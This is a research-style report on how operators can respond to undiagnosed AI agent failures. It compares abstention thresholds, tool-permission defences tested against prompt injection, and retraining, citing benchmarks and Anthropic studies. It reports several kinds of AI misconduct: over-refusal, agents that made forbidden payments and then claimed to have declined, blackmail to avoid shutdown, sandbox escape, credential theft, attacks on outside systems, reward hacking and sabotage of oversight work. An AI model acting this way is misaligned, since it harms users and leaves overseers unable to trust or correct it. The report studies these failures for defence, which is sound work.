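A system can avoid every error by answering nothing, so experiments also have to measure over-refusal. Some benchmarks do this with safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program rather than a person. A model that refuses this question has reacted to the wording. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two such benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, as evidence that safety training makes models refuse legitimate requests. Because these benchmarks consist of borderline cases, their scores don't predict refusal rates in live traffic.

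Recent tests of abstention apply the same idea to doubt instead of danger, by pairing each task that a model should do with a nearly identical one that it should decline. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In one version a right answer is present, and in the other a wrong one replaces it. Eight recent models answered each version three times. The published totals imply these figures for five of them:

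| Model | Coverage, right answer present | Error among those answers | Coverage, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 37% | about 8% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52% | about 41% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | about 30% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | about 41% | 90% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 100% | about 48% | 99% |

Astra declined 63% of the questions that had a right answer and was rarely wrong on the rest. Sonnet declined nearly half, but its error rate was about the same as that of Gemini, which declined 6%. A model that abstains often therefore isn't necessarily declining the right questions.

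Removing the right answer should have made every model decline, but it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra had the largest increase, at 11 points. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false, which is strict because a model may decline when it lacks information about the finding. No expert checked the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

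Liu and colleagues built similar pairs for agents. Their 263 pairs run in simulated workplaces with working tools, and the two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or two records that disagree. An agent passes only if it does the first task and declines the second. An agent that ignores this detail and acts with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs of the 17 models, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the agents did 81% of the tasks they should have done and declined 59% of those they should have declined. Gemini 3 Flash was the most inclined to act, doing 92% of the first kind and declining 44% of the second. For Opus 4.7 the figures were 77% and 79%, though some of its failures to act may be due to lack of skill rather than too much caution.

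The agents were weakest on conflicting evidence, where the office most needs them to stop, and passed only 28% of those pairs. An invoice whose bank details disagree with the supplier register would fall into this category. The agents were no more likely to abstain when the task would change something than when it only asked for a report. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent took the forbidden action and then told the user that it had declined, so a company that counted refusals from the agent's messages would have recorded these runs as successes. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

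### When nobody has marked the errors

All of these experiments required somebody to know the right response. Phalod had an answer key, Davidov and colleagues trained their network on marked solutions, and Liu and colleagues wrote the reason for stopping into each task. When a failure is undiagnosed, the operator doesn't know the reason to stop and discovers errors only later, if at all.

A threshold can stop working without any obvious sign when the prompt changes. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B, then changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit, while the system still answered 67% of the questions. Setting a new threshold using marked answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, with 36% of the questions answered. Without those marked answers, an operator would have seen only that the system answered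 somewhat fewer questions than it had with the old prompt.

Exam questions require a manageable number of marked answers. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B to a new set of questions, 25 marked examples were too few to justify answering anything. With 50 examples the system could answer 28% of the questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%. Llama gets about 18% of those questions wrong, so 500 examples contain about 88 errors from which to judge the confidence score. The office agent gets only 0.3% of its payments wrong, so collecting 88 wrong payments would take nearly 15 months.

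Mistakes in the marking can also make the threshold too high or too low. When Salem and colleagues reversed 10% of the marks at random, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 9%. Most of its answers were right, so most of the reversals marked right answers as wrong, and the system became more cautious. In an office the mistakes have the opposite effect, because a wrong payment nobody has noticed counts as correct. The company would then set its threshold too low and let through more wrong payments than it expected.

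## Experiments on tool permissions

Unlike a threshold for abstention, a tool permission doesn't require anyone to mark the model's errors first. Most experiments on tool permissions test them against prompt injection. Researchers hide hostile instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and count how often the agent carries them out.

### Why prompt injection is the usual test

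Prompt injection is hard to prevent because it exploits an ability that agents need, which is to change their task in response to what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that starts to summarise a GitLab issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and decides to cover both. The user is probably glad of that change, but hostile text changes an agent's task in the same way. Training can't guarantee that a model will resist, so designers assume that some attacks will deceive the agent, and they limit what it can do afterwards.

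The weakness is also convenient to study in experiments. The office agent's wrong payments are rare, so a company testing a restriction would have to wait a long time to see failures. A researcher who plants an instruction can produce a failure on demand and knows beforehand which action would be harmful.

Most of these experiments use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. After each run, a program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what the agent did.

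The benchmark produces two main scores. Task completion is the share of tasks the agent finishes correctly, measured with and without an attack. Attack success is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that did nothing would resist every attack, so attack success means little without task completion. *CT0* (2026) gives an example on 32 AgentDojo tasks, using guard models, a different kind of defence from tool permissions. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64 but also cut completed tasks from 23 to 13. Another cut successful attacks to 2 and still let the agent complete 22 tasks.

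### Choosing the tools before reading anything

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email from Dana about the budget, but somebody has hidden an instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.

AgentDojo came with a simple defence called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any email, the model picks the tools it will need for the user's request. A summary requires only the tool that reads email, so the system removes the others. If the agent then opens Dana's message and follows the hidden instruction, it can't send mail because it no longer has the tool to do so.

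Without a defence, the benchmark's main attack succeeded against the language model GPT-4o in about 48% of cases. With the filter, the strongest attack that Debenedetti and colleagues tried succeeded in 7.5%. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes task completion with the filter on this benchmark as high. The filter does well here because many of the tasks only require reading, while the attacks require the agent to change or send something.

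The filter cannot help in the 17% of cases where the task and the attack need the same tools. If the user asks for a reply to Dana, the filter has to leave the sending tool available, and the model can then use it to follow the hidden order. The filter also fails when the result of one step determines which tool comes next, because the model has to choose its tools before it sees that result.

### Separating the plan from the data

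Debenedetti and another group of researchers published a more elaborate design, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Following the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the email task would go like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds Dana's message, gets a summary of it and shows the summary to the user.
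2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the message.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The hidden instruction reaches only the second model, which cannot call a tool or instruct the planner. The instruction can still corrupt the summary.

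The tags matter when a task involves sending something. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares the design with an ordinary sandbox, which either permits or forbids all email. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can leak private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can use the tags to check where the data came from and block that particular message.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) gives CaMeL's published completion rate on AgentDojo as 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That evaluation counted two attacks as successful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) attributes one to the user telling the agent to follow the instructions in a document, which CaMeL does not claim to make safe, and the other to a scoring error. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) had the same error in its own results. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted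 a review that named the attacker's hotel, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack.

A rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus* shows that much of the protection comes from the policy check. With the check off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Turning it on stopped every attack, but task completion fell sharply. Separating the two models preserves the plan, but hostile text can still change the data the plan uses, such as an account number.

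### Written policies that can change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent and checks each tool call against a written policy, whose rules cover arguments as well as tool names. For the summary, the policy might let the agent search for Dana's message about the budget and read it. No rule mentions sending mail, so the software blocks any attempt to do so.

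A language model writes the policy from the user's request and can revise it as the agent learns more. For example, a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's "TODOs for the week" email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read more email and to post on Slack.

When the model proposes a new policy, a logic program checks whether it would allow any call that the old policy blocked. If the new policy only removes permissions, it takes effect at once. If it adds any, a person must approve the change, unless a preset rule approves or refuses all such requests. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests added permissions.

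With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. In its revised evaluation, as quoted by Singh and Srinivasa, the completion rate fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack and rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. These figures come from a setting that approved every added permission automatically, so the result depended on the policy-writing model, which hostile text seldom misled. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

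Other researchers have found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, includes a rerun of CaMeL and Progent on the full benchmark:

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29 of 97 | 195 of 629 | 0 of 629 |
| Progent | 59 of 97 | 337 of 629 | 24 of 629 |

CaMeL completed 30% of the tasks without an attack, compared with its published 77%, and Progent completed 61%, compared with 76%. Some of the gap may come from adapting the released code to a common test. The results also depend on the policies. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), Progent ran with hand-written policies. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed about 60% of banking cases and 88% of office cases under attack.

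### Showing a risky tool only when the task needs it

Risk-aware causal gating, a system by Iyer and Suresh Babu, hides risky tools until they are needed and authorised. In one of their test tasks, the agent has to summarise Dana's budget email. The shortest route is to search for the email, read it and summarise it, and the system shows the agent only the next tool on that route. Sending mail is not part of the route, so the agent never sees the sending tool. If the user instead asks the agent to reply to Dana, the route ends with sending, and the sending tool appears once a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

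The first test of the filter used a simple program in place of a language model. The program followed every injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible to it.

| Tools visible to the agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 100% | 100% |
| Next useful tool, ignoring risk | 100% | 25% |
| Next useful tool, with the risk check | 100% | 0% |

Iyer and Suresh Babu then repeated the last two tests with seven language models. Every model made the harmful call in exactly 25% of trials without the risk check and in none with it. These uniform results reflect the design of the test more than the behavior of the models. The researchers had built a dangerous shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks, which accounts for the 25%. Where the software allowed it, they also forced the models to pick one of the tools shown, so a model had little chance to refuse.

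The perfect completion rate is also less impressive than it looks, because Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, the attacks and the tool descriptions themselves, so the filter always had the right route. In a real office, somebody would have to describe every tool correctly and translate each request into a goal. They leave a test on AgentDojo for future work. When they let hostile text forge an authorisation, attack success returned to 25%.

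### Which legitimate tasks fail

AgentDojo favours defences that plan ahead, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require it, with an average of seven steps. Their tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so a defence cannot ignore everything that looks like an instruction. The table shows how many tasks two models completed when not under attack, and how often attacks succeeded.

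| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 of 60 | 37.8% | 31 of 60 | 20.6% |
| Tool filter | 5 of 60 | 4.2% | 1 of 60 | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0 of 60 | 0% |
| Progent | 4 of 60 | 1.7% | 15 of 60 | 1.6% |

The tool filter removed tools that looked irrelevant at the start but could be needed later. For instance, a purchase may require a one-time code sent by email after the filter has removed the email tool. CaMeL wrote its whole program before the task's requirements were clear, and completed no tasks. Progent can revise its policies, but it made more mistakes when there were more tools, and these built up until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

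Li and colleagues told all the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because otherwise they often stopped to ask. An agent that can ask a person for a missing permission might lose less performance. Even so, an operator should not expect the small losses on AgentDojo to hold for open-ended work.

Other tasks fail because the policy is too coarse. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of approved payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks. When there was no attack, task completion fell from 100% to 80%, entirely because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

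Singh and Srinivasa show how an operator might refine such a rule. Their coding agent had to upload a status report, and an attacker wanted it to include a secret. With no network access, the agent leaked nothing, but it completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. All the failed runs were uploads. Singh and Srinivasa then let a separate program send the agent's requests to the approved service. The uploads worked again, but some of them now contained the secret because the rule checked their destination but not their contents.

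In a later test, the program accepted only reports that matched an exact format. It stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. A version that tolerated such differences accepted both harmless reports and still stopped the attacks. The tests were small and used one model, but they suggest that a better rule can make the program more useful without weakening its protection.

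### Weighing completion against attacks

Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Let *a* be the share of tasks that contain an attack, *s* the reduction in attack success, and *l* the reduction in task completion. If a successful attack costs *h* and a completed task is worth *v*, the restriction pays for itself when

*h* / *v* > *l* / (*a* · *s*)

Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack. On AgentDojo, Progent reduces task completion by 3.1 percentage points and attack success by 38.9, so it is worthwhile if preventing one successful attack is worth more than completing about 80 tasks. On the open-ended tasks with GPT-4o, it reduces completion by 46.7 points and attack success by 36.1, which raises the break-even point to about 1,300 tasks. The restriction might still be worthwhile for an agent that can move large sums, but it would not be for one that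 books meeting rooms. These estimates leave out the smaller effect on whether the agent completes the attacked tasks.

The reduction in attack success also depends on the model and the attack. Most of these tests use fixed attacks, but a real attacker could adapt to the defence, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn against judging a defence by their default attacks alone. Newer models, however, resist the old attacks well. In the test of approved payees, neither of two 2026 models carried out the attacker's goal in any of its 20 undefended cases, so against that attack the list of payees only made the agent less useful. A better attack might produce a different result, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks are weak against the latest models.

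AgentDojo's scoring can err in either direction. According to *Bounded Agents*, the benchmark may not count a success even when the agent makes the harmful call, because the data the attacker wanted was not yet available. The hotel review is an example of the opposite error. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore uses a second count, which treats an attack as failed if the policy denied every identifiable call the attack needed.

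### When there is no attacker

The completion rates without an attack are the easiest results to apply to an undiagnosed failure, because an operator who imposed the same restriction for any reason would see the same drop in completion on similar tasks. Attack success rates are harder to apply because they measure how often a model obeys hostile text, not how often it goes wrong by itself.

Some tests replace the model with a program, so the results do not depend on the model's behaviour. The obedient program of Iyer and Suresh Babu is one example. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes another, built on seL4, an operating-system kernel that can confine an agent to the functions its task needs. In that test, a script plays an attacker with full control of the agent. Such tests measure only what the permissions allow, so if the script cannot cause a harm, a malfunctioning model with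 the same permissions cannot cause it either.

Restrictions that block attacks may not prevent accidents, which are likely to involve different actions. An attacker usually wants something unrelated to the user's task, so a system can block the attack by removing access the task doesn't need. But the office agent makes its wrong payments with the tool it is supposed to use, which both the tool filter and causal gating would allow. Progent could restrict the account number, but if its policy-writing model misread the invoice in the same way, the policy would permit the wrong payment.

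CaMeL could stop some of these payments if its policy accepted account numbers only from the supplier register. This would block numbers that the agent made up or copied from a bad invoice. But CaMeL protects the plan from hostile text, not from the planner's own mistakes. If the planning model looks up the wrong supplier, the account number will still be tagged as coming from a trusted source.

Letting a language model choose the permissions is riskier when that model may have caused the failure. In Progent's main tests, GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that models also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need, even when not under attack. After an undiagnosed failure, it is safer for the operator to write the rules, or at least to approve any added permission.

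Even good rules about tools cannot catch an error in the work itself. An agent summarising Dana's email might get the budget figure wrong. The tool filter, CaMeL, Progent and causal gating would all let the summary through, because the agent used only the tools the task required.

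## Experiments that bear on retraining without a diagnosis

Retraining might correct errors that tool permissions don't prevent, such as a wrong figure in a summary, even if nobody knows the cause. Two 2026 studies compare training with a lighter measure, one for abstention and the other for tool choice. The researchers in both studies knew which behaviour they wanted to change, so their task was easier than repairing an undiagnosed failure.

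### Training a model to abstain

An operator can let a model answer every question and withhold the answers with low confidence scores, or train the model to decline by itself. Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches on three small open models and three sets of factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. They tested three training methods:

- R-Tuning teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge.
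- TruthRL gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.
- UCPO is similar but adjusts the value of declining during training.

Each trained model answers a certain share of the questions, and that share is hard to change after training. Zhang and colleagues measured it, then set a confidence threshold so that the original model answered the same share. They also trained a model only to answer accurately, with no reward for declining, and applied a confidence threshold to that model. The confidence scores in this table come from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether an answer is right.

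| Training method | Error of the model trained to abstain | Error of the original model with a threshold | Error of the accuracy-trained model with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Only TruthRL did better than a threshold on the original model. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate into parts. Let φ be the coverage, as before, and *r*₀ the original model's error rate when it answers everything. Let *D* be the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong, and let *A* be the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. Then

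error rate = *r*₀/φ − *A* − *D* · (1 − φ)/φ

Suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the operator wants it to answer only 700. If it would have gotten 84% of the 300 declined questions wrong, 148 errors remain, or 21.1% of the answers. If training also corrects a net 35 answers, 113 errors remain, or 16.1%.

On average, *D* was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, a score based on whether several sampled answers agree in meaning. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage came from better answers, with *A* averaging 5.1%.

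This suggests training for accuracy and leaving abstention to a threshold. Against three versions of TruthRL, that combination had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The advantage came from the study's one reasoning model, and on the other two, TruthRL was better by an average of 0.3 points.

A threshold is also much easier to adjust. After a failure, an operator may want to cut coverage from 75% to 40% within the hour, and with a threshold this takes one change to a setting. When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for declining, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. An operator can add a threshold to a model trained to abstain, but this can only lower its coverage.

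Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially in the Llama model. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training. An operator who combines retraining with abstention should likewise expect to refit the score and reset the threshold.

### Training an agent to choose weaker tools

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang and colleagues gave agents 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three of them, such as an administrator's override, were more powerful than necessary. Each weaker tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent called it. An agent failed the test if it used a powerful tool while it still had a weaker one to try.

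Of the 11 models, Qwen3-8B failed most often, in 64.9% of tasks, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet each failed in fewer than 10%. The temporary errors caused most of GPT-5.2's failures. It chose a powerful tool first only 5 times, and after trying one or two weaker tools 48 times. An agent that is refused permission to use a tool might similarly look for a more powerful way to do the task.

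General safety training did little to reduce agents' unnecessary use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5% and another's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But unnecessary use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first model, and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second.

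In a later test, the agent had written instructions to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. These instructions helped, but less once the weaker tools had started to return errors.

Training aimed at the behaviour itself worked better. The model first learned from 1,994 examples of good tool use, then was trained on about 1,200 other tasks, with a reward of 1 for finishing with weaker tools alone and −1 for turning to a powerful one too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. In one task, an editor wanted to correct the time stamp on an article while the publishing system was briefly unavailable. Before the training, a smaller Qwen model used an administrator's override. Afterwards, it sent a correction request through the normal channel and resent it when the first attempt timed out.

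The training had little effect on Qwen3-8B's other abilities. Its score fell by 0.3 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and by 1 point on school maths, and barely changed on a test of tool selection. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost 3.3 points on the tool test. The researchers built the training tasks on the same design as the tasks that tested the habit, so the results don't establish how well the habit would carry over to a real workplace.

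After training, Qwen3-8B still chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in about 147 of the 544 tasks. Software that withheld those tools would have reduced that number to zero without making any task impossible, because the weaker tools were always enough in this test. In real work, some tasks need a powerful tool, and a trained agent could still use it for those.

Instructions are weaker still. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while referring to them in their reasoning. In a September 2026 assessment of security exercises during which its models had attacked outside systems, Anthropic measured how quickly an instruction loses its effect. It replayed part of a session by Claude Mythos 5 and inserted a message telling the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays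 when the message came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when three turns of its own activity came in between. A network rule would have blocked the same connections in both cases.

### Retraining on a suspected cause

Yang and colleagues could train directly on the behaviour they wanted because they had designed the test. Anthropic faced a harder case with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cause was unclear at first. Anthropic's behavioural training might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour, it might have spread from other parts of training, or the safety training might have had a gap.

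The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the ones it had failed. They then tried training on conversations without tools, in which a user describes their own ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The table shows how often each version misbehaved in the original kind of scenario.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
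| Similar scenarios, in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results, but the advice data did better on a broader set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to the test can hide a problem without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios.

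The quality of the advice mattered as much as its subject. When the researchers skipped having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. A developer could therefore choose the right kind of data and still repair the model poorly.

These experiments also helped identify the cause. Nearly all the earlier safety training had been chat without tools, and adding tools to that training substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the model didn't need them. Further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, didn't bring the problem back. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible.

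An operator can learn from retraining in this way only if it can reproduce the failure. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test runs, so an operator could tell a good repair from a poor one with a few hundred runs. The office agent fails too rarely for a few hundred runs to be enough.

### Cheating during training

Training can also create the fault an operator later wants to remove. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks its work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

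Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers gave the model information on how to cheat and then trained it. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had taught it. In 12% of trials on the project's own code, it tried to sabotage work that would help detect such behaviour.

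Anthropic then gave the model standard safety training, based on human feedback, using ordinary conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the repair had succeeded. One possible explanation is that the training covered only chat, the same gap that Kutasov and colleagues blame for the blackmail. This is simpler than the explanation IBTimes UK suggests, that the model behaved well when it sensed that somebody was watching.

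Three other measures worked better: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last of these almost eliminated the blatant misbehaviour. Of the three, only varied safety training is available to a developer who doesn't suspect that cheating caused the misbehaviour.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger experiment that deliberately recreated the suspected cause. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments, all known to be exploitable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems. In one, it attacked a system it had described as real. Another language model simulated the results of every tool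 call, so no real system was at risk (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

The version of the model without this training never launched an unauthorised attack. The two versions differ only in that training, so this is good evidence that reward hacking can produce such behaviour. It doesn't establish that reward hacking caused the real incidents that inspired the exercises, and Qi and colleagues call reward hacking only a plausible risk factor.

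The model in this experiment appeared well behaved when it had no obvious scorer to satisfy, and the researchers found its problem very hard to detect with normal evaluations. A developer who retrained it and then ran only those evaluations would see good results whether or not the retraining had worked.

Other findings leave the size of the effect uncertain. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that another model trained by reinforcement learning did not misbehave on some of the tests from the November paper. However, that model rarely succeeded in cheating, so it may not have learned the habit well enough to show the effect. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that exploits learned through reinforcement learning were in several cases more persistent than those copied from examples. A repair that removes a fault that researchers planted with examples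 may therefore work less well on one that arose during ordinary training.

### Going back three days

Sometimes a developer can return to a version that never learned the fault. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also filling its answers with caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a copy saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the training environments so that it wouldn't learn them again.

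The rollback took little extra work because Anthropic noticed the problem early and had a suitable copy of the model. Anthropic also had a good idea of the cause, because some training environments mentioned a reviewer and the habit seemed to have spread from those. If it had rolled the model back without changing those environments, the model would probably have learned the same habits again. The office company has no similar evidence about what caused its problem.

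Finding the faulty part of the training can take much longer than three days. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its main training environments for about a month and overhauled the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable scoring and broken tasks. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A developer who retrains without fixing such a flaw may teach the model the same fault again.

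### The same scenario on older and newer models

Anthropic's September assessment compares eight of its models in simulations of recent incidents. In one scenario, the model has to find a hidden piece of data during a security exercise, but the only solution is outside the systems it is allowed to access. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into another organisation's system. In the other, the model has to finish a coding task that it can complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated test environment.

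| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios. But in the security exercise, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 both acted harmfully more often than the older Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it took severely harmful actions in a third of the security exercises. If Anthropic had tested it only on the sandbox tasks, the fault would have seemed to be gone.

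These figures don't show the effect of any single repair, because the models differ in their training data, environments and abilities. The absolute rates are also hard to interpret, because an automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In a live test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

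Anthropic also gave its models the records of three real incidents, each cut off just before a harmful action, and let them take the next turn. Opus 5 always declined to continue the record from Mythos 5, but it declined only about half the time with the one from Opus 4.7 and almost never with the one from an unreleased research model. A single incident is therefore a poor test of a repair, even when the test reproduces the exact circumstances of the original failure.

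In a better-controlled experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with more exercises in good conduct. In some exercises of this kind, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The researchers then graded how far each version explained away prohibitions or evidence that its targets were real, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with more of these exercises about 2.8. Anthropic never found a single root cause for the behaviour, so this is evidence that broad retraining can reduce a fault nobody has fully explained. However, the test covered only 12 simulated scenarios and graded the model's reasoning rather than the harm it did.

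Anthropic could have released a version of Mythos 5 trained with some early exercises of this kind. It chose the version without them because staff found it more usable, and because the difference in alignment scores looked no larger than the usual variation between training runs. It now considers that decision a mistake. It had feared that the exercises made the model lazier, but now doubts that they did. So retraining can also seem to make a model less useful, which may lead a developer to reject a good repair.

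### How far a repair reaches

A major advantage of retraining is that nobody has to list the harmful actions beforehand. If retraining corrects whatever makes the office agent choose the wrong account, it prevents wrong payments, emails with the wrong bank details, and any harm from the same fault that nobody has thought to block. The agent also keeps its payment tool.

The experiments give this argument some support. Advice conversations without tools changed how Claude Sonnet 4 behaved when it had tools, and training Qwen3-8B to prefer weaker tools did little harm to its performance elsewhere. Retraining may also become easier. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that worked on repairs for ten alignment failures, and predicts that such automated retraining could soon become practical.

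A repair aimed at the symptoms may work only in situations where somebody has tested it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. Similarly, if every corrected invoice in the office agent's training data has the account number at the bottom of the page, the agent may learn to copy whatever number is there. It would then pass a test on similar invoices but pay the wrong account when a supplier uses another layout.

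AgentAlign and the safety training on ordinary conversations both had this weakness. A repair that works at first may also not last, and Anthropic did not test whether its automated repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. A tool permission stays in force when the model's weights change, as long as nobody alters the software that enforces it.

In the earlier calculation, retraining the office agent and then reopening payments for good was cheaper than a permanent restriction only if the repair had more than a 57% chance of working. A company that estimates this chance from invoices like its training examples will probably overestimate it. It would get a better estimate by leaving some suppliers and layouts out of the training data and testing the retrained agent on those before reopening payments. If the agent still chooses wrong accounts, but only for those invoices, staff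 will also have a new clue to the cause.

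## Figures from deployed systems

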